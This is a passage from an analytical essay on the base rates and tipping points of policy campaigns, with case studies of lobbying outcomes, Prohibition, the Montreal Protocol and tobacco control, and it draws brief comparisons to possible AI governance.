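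Tipping points can also occur among policymakers. In Baumgartner and Jones's original theory, a new image of an issue encourages other committees, agencies or courts to claim authority over it, and their involvement spreads the new image further. This happened with American nuclear power when its image changed from a source of limitless cheap electricity to a radioactive danger. A lobbying campaign can therefore also have increasing returns if it wins over officials whom other officials follow.

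### How often lobbying changes policy

Theories of sudden change don't give a base rate, the share of all campaigns that succeed. The best evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). To avoid picking famous fights, the researchers sampled organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, where more active organisations were more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes, and the researchers followed each for about four years, beginning between 1999 and 2002.

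| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

When policy changed, it usually changed a lot. Of the 40 issues with any change after four years, 27 had significant change, which is hard to reconcile with incrementalism.

People can reasonably disagree about whether 40 out of 98 is a low success rate. Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, asks whether it shows a bias towards the status quo or shows how often policy changes. A commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute suggests that the rate might have passed 50% over a longer period, which is plausible. Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first two years, and on 15% of the remaining issues in the next two. If that second rate had continued, policy would have changed on about half the issues after six years. The slowdown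 fits the earlier argument that failure is evidence of a high threshold, since policy changes first on the easiest issues.

A new campaign's chance of getting what it wants within four years is probably below 40%. Lobbying on two-thirds of the issues had started at least two years before the study began. The study also counted an issue as changed regardless of who benefited, and rival groups wanted different changes on 22 issues. Modest changes usually gave advocates only part of what they had asked for.

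Resources had only a weak connection with winning. Baumgartner and colleagues combined lobbying budgets, campaign contributions, staff, membership and other resources into an index for each side of each issue. The index's correlation with success was 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

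One reason is that wealthy groups attract wealthy opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Where the defenders of existing policy were much richer, they won on six of seven issues. Where the side seeking change was much richer, policy changed on five of twelve, hardly better than the rate for all issues. Resources mattered more in a statistical model that controlled for other factors. Moving a challenger's resource advantage over its opponents from the 20th to the 80th percentile raised its chance of some change within two years from 17% to 32%, but the effect had disappeared after four years.

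These results suggest that a donor can't count on simply spending enough to push a campaign past a threshold it has nearly reached. A campaign could still lose by cutting its spending, because if both sides spend until they are evenly matched, money will look useless in the data even though either side would lose by stopping.

The president's position mattered far more than money. Policy changed significantly within four years on eight of the twelve issues where the administration pushed for change, but on only three of the eighteen where it defended existing policy. A campaign that needs a federal law may gain more from winning over the White House than from a large budget increase, though presidents may also prefer to join fights they expect to win.

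### Whether public support produces laws

Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the lobbying study's finding that resources have a weak effect with Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's conclusion that policy responds to affluent Americans and hardly at all to everyone else. If Gilens and Page were right, persuading ordinary voters would be a poor way to get a law passed.

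In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that this conclusion came from a statistical mistake. Gilens had collected polls on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each became law within four years. In the full data, support from every income group made adoption more likely. But rich and middle-income people mostly wanted the same things (their support correlated at 0.94), so to separate their influence, Gilens looked only at policies on which two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points.

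That choice mixed two sets of policies. Policies that the rich liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support, and by definition they had relatively low support among the poor. Combining them with policies that the poor liked more made support from the poor look nearly irrelevant, even though policies with more support from the poor were more likely to be adopted within each set. Enns finds that policy reflects the general public's preferences, even after accounting for the positions of organised interests. The data can't show whose preferences count most, or how much influence the very rich have.

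Even so, popular proposals often fail. Gilens and Page calculated that policy changes with 80% support happened only about 43% of the time. Voters have approved a similar share, roughly 40%, of the initiatives on American state ballots since 1904. But most initiatives never reach the ballot. In California, only about a fifth of those cleared for signature-gathering over the past century did, and voters passed about a third of that fifth, so roughly one in fifteen became law. A campaign's base rate therefore depends heavily on whether the count includes every initiative cleared for signature-gathering or only those that reached the ballot.

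### Popular campaigns that failed

In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Polls then found that about 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. The following April, 54 senators voted for a bill to extend checks to sales at gun shows and online, but it needed 60 votes and failed. With support already that high, persuading more of the public could hardly have helped. The campaign needed six more votes from senators who expected the bill's opponents to care more about it on election day than its supporters would.

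The polls also overstated how many people would vote in favour after a hard-fought campaign. Maine voters rejected a similar measure in 2016, with about 48% in favour, and Nevada's passed by less than one percentage point. Congress did not act until 2022, after another school shooting, when it passed a much narrower law that included extra checks for buyers under 21.

The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The president and several large companies supported it, and it passed the House by 219 votes to 212. The Senate was busy with health care and never voted on it. The Democratic leadership gave up in July 2010, leaving the campaign with no law despite its win in the House.

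Climate advocates eventually succeeded by using budget rules that require only a simple majority in the Senate. The climate subsidies of 2022 passed this way, with the vice-president breaking a 50–50 tie. But in 2025 a later Congress used the same rules to repeal or cut back many of the subsidies.

The nuclear freeze movement came closest to looking like a tipping point in public opinion. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it. The House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate voted it down, and President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union eliminating a whole class of missiles. Historians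 dispute whether the movement helped bring about the treaty. If it did, it achieved something valuable even though it never won a freeze.

In all three cases, the public was much more supportive than the institution that had to act, so an estimate of these campaigns' tractability based on opinion polls would have been far too high.

### Prohibition: a sudden change that Congress and the states reversed

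American campaigners against alcohol overcame almost every barrier. The Anti-Saloon League backed candidates of either party who would vote for dry laws, even if the candidates themselves drank. About half the states had adopted such laws before Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in December 1917, and three-quarters of the states ratified it in 13 months. The First World War had created an opportunity by making it patriotic to save grain and to distrust German-American brewers.

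The Prohibition amendment looked permanent because repealing it would need two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and 36 of the 48 states. In 1930, its sponsor, Senator Morris Sheppard, said there was as much chance of repeal as of a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Repeal came three years later. Many people had never stopped drinking, organised crime supplied them, and the Depression made alcohol taxes and brewery jobs attractive again.

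The League had been very good at persuading legislators, but many people would not obey the law it won. Prohibition lasted almost 14 years. A donor in 1917 who counted on 50 years of benefits would have overvalued it more than threefold, even before considering whether it did more good than harm. Finnemore and Sikkink note that temperance also never reached a tipping point among countries, even though many of its organisers worked on the international campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

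### How famous successes inflate the odds

People who argue that a campaign is close to a tipping point usually cite other campaigns that reached one. Let p be the true share of campaigns that succeed, and suppose a success is k times as likely as a failure to be remembered. The share of successes among the campaigns people remember is then:

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

In the lobbying study, policy changed significantly on 27 of 98 issues, or 28%. If people are ten times as likely to remember an issue when policy changed significantly, such issues make up 79% of the cases they remember, and someone reasoning from those cases would overestimate the odds of change almost threefold. The error is larger when change is rarer. If the true rate is 5%, the rate among remembered cases is about 34%, nearly seven times too high.

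The same selection makes it hard to learn what successful campaigns did right. If eight in ten famous successes held mass rallies, that is evidence that rallies help only if a smaller share of failures held them, and few people study the failures. The freeze movement, for example, held one of the largest rallies in American history but did not win a freeze.

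## Ozone: from the first warning to a global phase-out

The campaign against ozone-depleting chemicals is one of the successes people remember, so it is a poor guide to the odds of winning. But it made no progress for several years, and the historical record is good enough to reconstruct what a donor could have known during that time.

### A fast start in America, then a stall

The ozone layer lies in the upper atmosphere and absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. CFCs cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, but their biggest use was as propellants in spray cans. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases drift up intact until sunlight breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone in a chain reaction. In 1971, researchers had suggested that each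 1% of ozone lost would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, describes how quickly Americans reacted. Although an executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was pure speculation, consumers cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate anything likely to harm the ozone layer, and in 1978 the agency banned CFCs from all but essential sprays. Production of CFC sprays fell by nearly 95% in a country that had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use. Sunstein thinks people acted because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is no hardship.

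The campaign had far less success abroad. Most European governments settled for voluntary codes, and Britain, which earned a good deal from exporting CFCs, listened closely to its large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). After Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980, the American government lost interest too. In 1982 members of its delegation to international talks said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The EPA got a new head in 1983, and the United States began asking other countries to copy its ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The talks were still deadlocked at the end of 1984.

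### From the Antarctic hole to a complete phase-out

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and "appropriate measures" but did not require cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. A large international review in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause heavy ozone losses worldwide. Serious bargaining over cuts began that December. The United States wanted a 95% reduction and the European Community wanted a freeze, and in Montreal in September 1987 they compromised on 50%.

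| Date | Agreement | CFC limits for industrialised countries |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | None |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| June 1990 | London amendments | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen amendments | 75% cut from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

Developing countries could increase their use for ten years, up to a limit, before making their own cuts. The negotiators also made the 50% cut the default. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, it would take effect unless two-thirds of the members, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to change it.

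DuPont's position changed in two stages. In 1986 it supported an international limit on CFCs but maintained that they posed no immediate danger. In early March 1988, its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. In mid-March, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning well beyond Antarctica, and less than two weeks later DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. By 1990, ICI and the European Community also supported a phase-out, and the London meeting that year agreed to end production by 2000.

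### Why joining paid once others had joined

According to UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven countries or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together represented at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The consumption threshold allowed any group of countries with more than a third of consumption to block the treaty, but it protected those that ratified early, because no country had to make cuts until most of the market was bound by the same rules. The treaty met both conditions on time.

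Its members also agreed not to trade with non-members in CFCs or in products containing them, such as refrigerators. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues that this ban is the main reason countries joined and complied. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how, in his account, each new member shrank the market open to non-members until a tipping point, when staying out cost more than joining.

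Suppose a country would lose $10 million a year if it couldn't trade in these goods with anyone, and switching to other chemicals would cost it $4 million a year. If treaty members hold 20% of the world market, staying out costs the country $2 million, which is less than the cost of switching, so it stays out. If they hold more than 40%, joining is cheaper. The treaty could not take effect until its members accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption, so this country would want to join from the first day.

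A poorer country whose switching costs are $8 million would wait until members held 80% of the market. If rich countries paid half of those costs, its threshold would fall to 40%. The London amendments set up a fund to help with such costs, and rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had complained that countries with less than a quarter of the global population had produced over 90% of the world's CFCs.

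Members never had to use the trade ban to punish anyone. Barrett thinks the threat worked because it was credible. Members had their own reasons to enforce the ban, since without it CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which also required a minimum number of ratifications but had no comparable penalty for staying out. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but soon gave up on its target.

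There is less evidence that the threshold caused countries to join. In the model in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016), membership can grow quickly because each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, or because the benefits of joining rise over time for everyone. Both were probably happening here, since CFC substitutes were improving while the market outside the treaty shrank. Sunstein also points out that many countries cut their CFC use sooner and by more than the treaty required. Those countries didn't need a threat, so Barrett's threshold probably mattered most for countries that had little to gain from a thicker ozone layer or couldn't afford the substitutes.

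People designed this threshold, which is its most useful feature for campaigns. A treaty's drafters can choose the entry conditions, trade rules and size of the fund to lower the number of members needed before the rest want to join. Money spent on drafting may therefore achieve more than the same amount spent on persuading one more government.

### What moved governments and producers

Much of the evidence about causes comes from Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, and from *Ozone Diplomacy*, by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Sunstein relies on both but puts more weight on American self-interest.

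The EPA estimated in the 1980s that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion. Even if that estimate was 65 times too high, the United States would have broken even by acting alone. Benedick describes a similar study by the president's economic advisers as "a major break" in an argument between the EPA, which wanted deep cuts, and the White House budget office, which didn't.

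That is good evidence that the estimates helped to settle the American position in 1987. But the estimates don't explain why deep cuts were under discussion, and the Senate had already voted 80 to 2 for a reduction of at least half. Nor do they explain the British position. Skin cancer was a risk in Britain too, yet the government resisted cuts until ICI saw that it could make money from substitutes. Parson gives most of the credit for the 50% cut to a group of American officials who took an extreme position and held it through months of opposition at home and abroad.

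The role of the Antarctic hole is harder to judge. It caught the public's imagination, and Sunstein thinks it transformed the politics of the talks. But Benedick recalled that the negotiators did not discuss it, because scientists had not yet established that CFCs were the cause. The 1986 review had more influence on the negotiators. The hole probably did more to make politicians want an agreement than to shape its terms.

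Substitutes made the cuts affordable, but companies developed them partly because of regulation. DuPont had shelved most of its research on them around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It also wanted the rules to bind as many countries as possible, so that foreign companies couldn't go on selling cheap CFCs. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

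The treaty then strengthened this effect. Barrett's pamphlet *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009) describes how expert panels, whose members worked closely with the industries concerned, told governments which uses of CFCs had an alternative. Governments tightened the limits for those uses, which gave companies a reason to look for the next alternative. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* finds a similar pattern among 647 environmental treaties, where those that restrict economic activity tend to have more amendments. That is only a correlation, and governments may write stricter rules into treaties they already intend to build on.

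Campaigners had the clearest effect in the 1970s. Public concern drove CFC sprays off American shelves and led to the ban, while European governments, whose voters cared less, did almost nothing. The ban left American producers with less to lose from a treaty and more reason to look for other products. The early campaign therefore contributed to the 1987 agreement, but more by changing producers' finances than by continuing to build public support. The phase-out had increasing returns because regulation and substitutes reinforced each other, not because a norm spread from person to person.

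### What a donor would have concluded in 1983

Suppose campaigners had spent $1 million a year since 1974, or $10 million in all, and that spray cans made up half of American CFC use. The United States used about half of the world's CFCs, so cutting its sprays by 95% removed about 24% of the original problem. In 1983 a donor who wanted to know what another million would achieve could have read this record in three ways:

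| Method | Estimated share of the problem solved by the next $1m |
|---|---|
| Average of all spending since 1974 | 2.4% |
| Logarithmic curve, counting from the first $1m | 1.0% |
| Results since the 1978 ban | 0% |

All three estimates use the same facts, and two of them are linear. The average looks high because it includes the easy victory over spray cans, which could not be repeated. Donors who followed the estimate based on recent results would have given up four years before the Montreal Protocol.

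The science seemed to support giving up. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1982 it had cut its estimate to between 5% and 9%. A careful donor would have lowered their estimates of both the problem's importance and the odds of solving it. Nobody could have counted on the later discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, and campaign money didn't pay for it.

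Even so, the estimate of zero was wrong on the information available in 1983, because the campaign could still sue the EPA at low cost. The agency had had the power to regulate CFCs since 1977. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued to make the agency use it, and the settlement gave the EPA a 1987 deadline to decide on new rules. American producers now faced possible rules that applied only to them, which made a treaty covering their competitors much more attractive. Someone who asked what the next million could pay for, and how likely it was to work, could have found this option without knowing about tipping points.

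The talks that seemed to be making no progress also helped governments prepare for a policy window. Governments had worked on the Vienna Convention for years before the Antarctic findings came out, so they already had a legal framework to which they could add cuts. They agreed on the first cuts 28 months after the findings were published.

A small chance of speeding up the treaty would have justified a grant. If having the treaty a year earlier was worth a thousandth of the benefits that the EPA later estimated, it was worth about $3.6 billion to the United States. A $1 million grant would then have paid for itself if it had a 1 in 3,600 chance of bringing the treaty forward by a year. But the EPA made its estimate after the science had changed, and most of the benefits come from deaths prevented over nearly two centuries, which a donor who discounts the distant future would value much less.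 The information available in 1983 justified a modest estimate, but not an estimate of zero. Much of the error in that modest estimate would have come from underestimating the harm rather than overlooking a threshold.

### The ozone layer today, and the treaty as a model

Every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009. Global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95% by the time Sunstein wrote, but some CFCs last for a century, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2022 edition of the official scientific assessment, which is published every four years, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

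The size of the hole varies with the weather, so one year's figure is little evidence of a trend. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The American weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

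Compliance has been very good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. Even with a permanent ban, enforcement still depended on atmospheric monitoring and a government willing to act on the findings.

The treaty remains a popular model for other problems. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) argues that it shows how quickly governments could cut some of the pollutants that warm the climate. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* applies the model to computer networks. In 2009, Barrett proposed something narrower, a separate agreement for HFCs, a group of CFC substitutes that spare the ozone layer but trap heat. Governments did much the same in 2016 with the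 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to cover HFCs. This is some evidence that the design works more than once, though both cases involved closely related chemicals and many of the same companies.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre is impressed that governments began negotiating while they were uncertain about both the harm and the cost of preventing it. This makes the case more encouraging for other problems where the evidence is incomplete. The main objection is that the ozone negotiators had advantages few others will have. In the Policy Exchange pamphlet, Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favorable": ozone loss harmed every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were best placed to sell the replacements. If an AI treaty required companies to stop building their most capable systems, they would have no obvious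 replacement to sell.

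## Tobacco: sudden laws and a slow fall in smoking

DuPont could make money from substitutes for CFCs, but tobacco companies had little to sell in place of cigarettes and fought regulation for decades. Campaigners still won laws that had long seemed unattainable, several of them in quick succession, so tobacco is a popular example of a social tipping point. Whether it is one depends on what is measured. Laws changed in bursts, as did customs about where people could smoke, but the share of people who smoke, which determines most of the deaths, fell slowly for sixty years.

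### Sixty years of gradual decline

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025, according to ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026). Gallup's latest polling figure is 11%, which matches its record low, according to Brenan's *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* (2026).

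| Period | Adults who smoked | Fall per decade | Legal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1985 | 42% to 30% | 6 points | Health warnings on packs, ban on broadcast advertising |
| 1985–1995 | 30% to 25% | 5 points | Ban on smoking on domestic flights, California's Proposition 99 |
| 1995–2005 | 25% to 21% | 4 points | 1998 settlement with the states, first statewide bans in bars |
| 2005–2015 | 21% to 15% | 6 points | Smoke-free laws in about 20 more states |
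| 2015–2025 | 15% to 9% | 6 points | National minimum age of 21 for buying tobacco |

Smoking fell most slowly in the decade with the biggest legal victory. The decline did speed up in proportional terms, since a fall of six points is a much larger share of 15% than of 42%. Some of that acceleration may be due to e-cigarettes, which about 7% of adults now use.

Smokers do influence one another. In a 2008 study that followed a large social network over three decades, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler found that when someone quit, their spouse became 67% less likely to smoke. But quitting is hard, and the national figures show no sign that this influence was strong enough to create a tipping point.

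### Laws that came in bursts

Smokers and their families sued the tobacco companies hundreds of times between the 1950s and the early 1990s without collecting any damages. In 1994 Mississippi tried a new approach and sued for the cost of treating sick smokers, and about 40 other states followed. In November 1998 the companies agreed to pay $206 billion and immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack. The states spent most of the money on things other than reducing smoking.

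Smoke-free laws spread almost as fast. At the end of 2000, no state banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars. Delaware became the first in 2002, and by the end of 2010, 25 states and the District of Columbia had such laws, according to the CDC, the federal public health agency. It projected that at this pace the whole country could have them by 2020, as Drug Store News reported in *CDC* (2011). Only North Dakota adopted one in the next four years, and more than twenty states still had no comprehensive law in 2020.

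The CDC's linear projection was too high. The states most willing to act had already done so, and the rest didn't follow just because half the country had. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that norms cascade once a third of countries adopt them, a threshold that would also have failed if applied to US states here.

Other governments also moved quickly. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004, and nearly all workplaces complied. Yet national surveys found that 27% of Irish adults smoked in 2002 and 29% in 2007. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that commits members to measures such as advertising bans and higher taxes, opened for signature in 2003 and took effect less than two years later. More than 180 countries and other parties have now joined. In a 2019 study, Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared global cigarette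 consumption before and after 2003 and found no significant change in the rate of decline. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but rose above the expected level in poorer ones.

### How smoking indoors became unacceptable

The best evidence for a tipping point is the change in where people smoke. The economist Karine Nyborg worked in an Oslo hospital in the early 1980s, where about half the nurses at staff meetings smoked, a few metres from patients' rooms. Within two decades, most Norwegian smokers wouldn't light up in a friend's living room without asking.

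Nyborg and Rege (2003) explain this in *On Social Norms* with a model in which the number of smokers never changes. Each smoker chooses between the inconvenience of going outside and the disapproval of others if they smoke indoors. Non-smokers disapprove more strongly when they are less used to breathing smoke. The model has two stable customs, with a tipping point between them. If everyone smokes indoors, non-smokers are used to it and hardly react, so smokers stay in. If everyone goes outside, anyone who lights up indoors gets a strong reaction, so smokers keep going out.

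A simplified version with made-up numbers shows what a law can do. Suppose smokers rate the nuisance of going outside at 6, and non-smokers' disapproval rises from 0 when they breathe smoke all day to 10 when they never do. The tipping point is 60% of smokers going outside, where disapproval equals the nuisance. If only 30% go outside, disapproval is 3, and those smokers soon stop. If 70% go outside, disapproval is 7, and the rest join them.

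Now suppose the government bans smoking in places where non-smokers spend 70% of their time. Even if every smoker still lights up in private homes, disapproval there rises to 7, so smokers start going outside. A law that covered only half of non-smokers' time would raise disapproval to 5, and customs at home wouldn't change unless a fifth of smokers were already going outside. Once every smoker goes outside, disapproval is 10, so the new custom would survive even if the government repealed the law.

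This version assumes strict enforcement, but Norway only partly enforced its 1988 law against smoking in workplaces and public places. Nyborg (2019) suggests in *No Man is an Island* that the law worked by changing expectations. Smokers expected more disapproval and went outside, and non-smokers then became less tolerant of smoke. In Greece, where smokers apparently expected nothing to change, an unenforced ban in 2010 had only small, temporary effects.

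The Norwegian evidence comes from a survey in 1999 that asked about visits to friends' homes, where the law didn't apply.

| Smoking indoors on visits without asking | 10–15 years earlier | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who said they usually did this | 37% | under 2% |
| Non-smokers who said their guests usually did this | 74% | 12% |

Smokers and non-smokers both described a large change, but they were recalling the earlier period. By 1999 smokers had a reason to play down habits that had become rude, which may explain why their figures are so much lower than the non-smokers'. The survey also doesn't compare the results with a country that passed no law, so it can't show how much would have changed without one.

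Crooked Timber's *Smoking bans and public norms* (2009), a blog post about the surprising success of the Irish and Italian bans, suggests that the old customs may already have been unstable. If so, the bans worked because they came late. A government that passed the same law in 1970 might have had the same experience as Greece.

Smoking is also easy to see and smell, which helped. *New analysis shows social norms can cross tipping points faster* (2016), a summary of research by Nyborg and others, contrasts indoor smoking with the misuse of antibiotics, which other people rarely notice and so can't easily discourage. Much of what AI companies do before releasing a system is also hidden from outsiders, so a norm about it would need inspections or disclosure to work the same way.

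### California's Proposition 99

In November 1988, Californians voted for Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and set aside part of the money for reducing smoking. The tax initially provided more than $100 million a year for anti-tobacco projects, including advertising and school programmes, and almost $20 million a year for research.

Californians already smoked less than other Americans, so comparing the state with the rest of the country would wrongly credit Proposition 99 with a gap that existed before it passed. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller instead compared California with a weighted average of states, drawn from 38 that had no large tobacco-control programme of their own and had not raised cigarette taxes sharply. They chose the weights so that the average matched California as closely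 as possible before 1989 on cigarette sales, cigarette prices and other predictors of smoking.

The best match was about 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. In 1988, cigarette sales were 90 packs per person in California, 92 in this "synthetic California" and 114 in the 38 states on average. The real and synthetic figures had also moved together since 1970, which makes it more plausible that they would have kept doing so without Proposition 99.

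From 1989 to 2000, sales in California were lower than in the synthetic version by an average of almost 20 packs per person a year, or about 25%. The law took effect on a single day, but its effect grew over more than a decade, reaching 26 packs in 2000.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, Abadie and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the 38 other states, as if that state had passed Proposition 99. For every state, they calculated the ratio of how badly its synthetic version fitted after 1988 to how badly it fitted before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of all 39 states. If the programme had no effect and California were a state picked at random, it would have a 1 in 39 chance (2.6%) of ranking first.

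The size of the effect is less certain. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz had earlier compared California with the rest of the country and estimated a reduction of 14 packs in 1997, while Abadie and colleagues estimated 24. Mendez, in *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, reanalysed the data and got reductions of 13 to 20 packs with most methods. A comparison with Nevada alone gave no clear result, and a forecast from California's own earlier trend gave an increase instead of a reduction. Smuggling from other states could exaggerate the effect, but Abadie and colleagues think only massive smuggling could explain a reduction as large as theirs.

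### What the money bought

California had roughly 31 million people in these years, so 20 fewer packs each comes to about 620 million packs a year. If the programme cost $100 million a year and caused the whole fall, each pack avoided cost 16 cents. But the tax must have caused some of it. The tax raised the price of a pack by about a fifth, and economists usually find that a 10% price rise cuts sales by about 4%. The tax would then explain a fall of about 8%, or a third of the total, which raises the programme's cost to about 24 cents per pack avoided.

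The historian Robert Proctor estimates that smoking causes about one death for every million cigarettes, or 50,000 packs. On that basis, the programme prevented a death for every $8,000 to $12,000 it spent. Even if this rough figure is ten times too low, the programme prevented deaths cheaply by the standards of American health care.

The results also varied with the budget. In 1991 the legislature diverted much of the money to medical services with little connection to tobacco, and in 1992 the governor stopped the advertising. The American Lung Association sued and got the campaign restored by the end of the year, though with less money. Fichtenberg and Glantz estimated that Proposition 99 sped up the yearly fall in cigarette sales by 2.7 packs per person before the cuts, but by only 0.7 packs from 1993 to 1997. The easiest smokers to persuade may have quit first, so the cuts may not explain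 the whole difference. Still, an evaluator could roughly estimate within a few years how a larger or smaller budget would change the results, which is rarely possible with a campaign for a single law.

The CDC's later national campaign, "Tips from Former Smokers", also had fairly steady returns. Its advertisements showed people living with the effects of smoking. Government researchers estimated that the first round in 2012 cost $48 million and led about 100,000 people to quit for good, or $480 per person. Yolonda Richardson, who leads the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, cites later estimates that the campaign has helped more than 1 million people quit and saved over $7.3 billion in health care costs. These figures depend on models of how many people would have quit anyway. The Trump administration has since ended the campaign and closed the CDC office that ran it.

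### Local laws and the industry's response

Before Proposition 99, California's campaigners tried to win smoke-free areas through statewide ballot measures. They lost in 1978 and 1980, both times after heavy spending by tobacco companies, and then turned to city councils. Councillors knew local campaigners personally, and the companies found it hard to fight in dozens of towns at once. With help from Proposition 99 money, about 140 Californian communities passed laws for completely smoke-free restaurants between 1989 and 2000, where none had existed before.

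Local laws protected nearly two-thirds of the state's workers by 1993. The legislature banned smoking in enclosed workplaces in 1994, and by 1996 more than 90% of workers had a smoke-free workplace. Businesses in many towns had shown that they could operate under such a law before the state acted, and the statewide law had less to change.

The industry responded by spending more on lobbying. Abadie and colleagues cite figures showing that tobacco lobbyists spent ten times as much in California in 1991–92 as in 1985–86. Companies also asked state legislatures to pass weak smoking laws that stopped towns from passing stricter ones, a tactic called preemption. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, admitted in 1995 that the industry couldn't win at the local level, so it had made preemption its first priority. More recently, AI companies have sought to preempt state laws.

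Campaigners learned to oppose weak statewide bills, even ones that looked like progress. In 1994 Philip Morris backed a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced local laws with looser state rules, and 71% of voters rejected it. Elsewhere, campaigners worked to repeal state preemption of local smoking laws. Illinois let its towns pass such laws again from 2006, many did, and a statewide ban followed in 2008. The number of states that preempted local smoking laws fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009.

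The local strategy changed how returns grew with effort. A campaign in 140 towns faces 140 thresholds instead of one, and some of them are low. It wins the easy towns first and can use each result to decide whether to continue. This resembles working on many separate problems, for which Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns. Preemption threatened that advantage by forcing campaigners back to a single threshold in the state capital, where the industry was strongest.

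### Generational sales bans

Some governments now want to end smoking by banning tobacco sales to everyone born after a certain date. New Zealand passed such a law in December 2022, but a new government repealed it in early 2024, before the ban began. Malaysia's government dropped a similar plan in 2023. Brookline, Massachusetts, adopted its own version in 2020, and other towns in the state copied it after the state's highest court upheld it in 2024. The Maldives introduced a national ban of this kind in November 2025.

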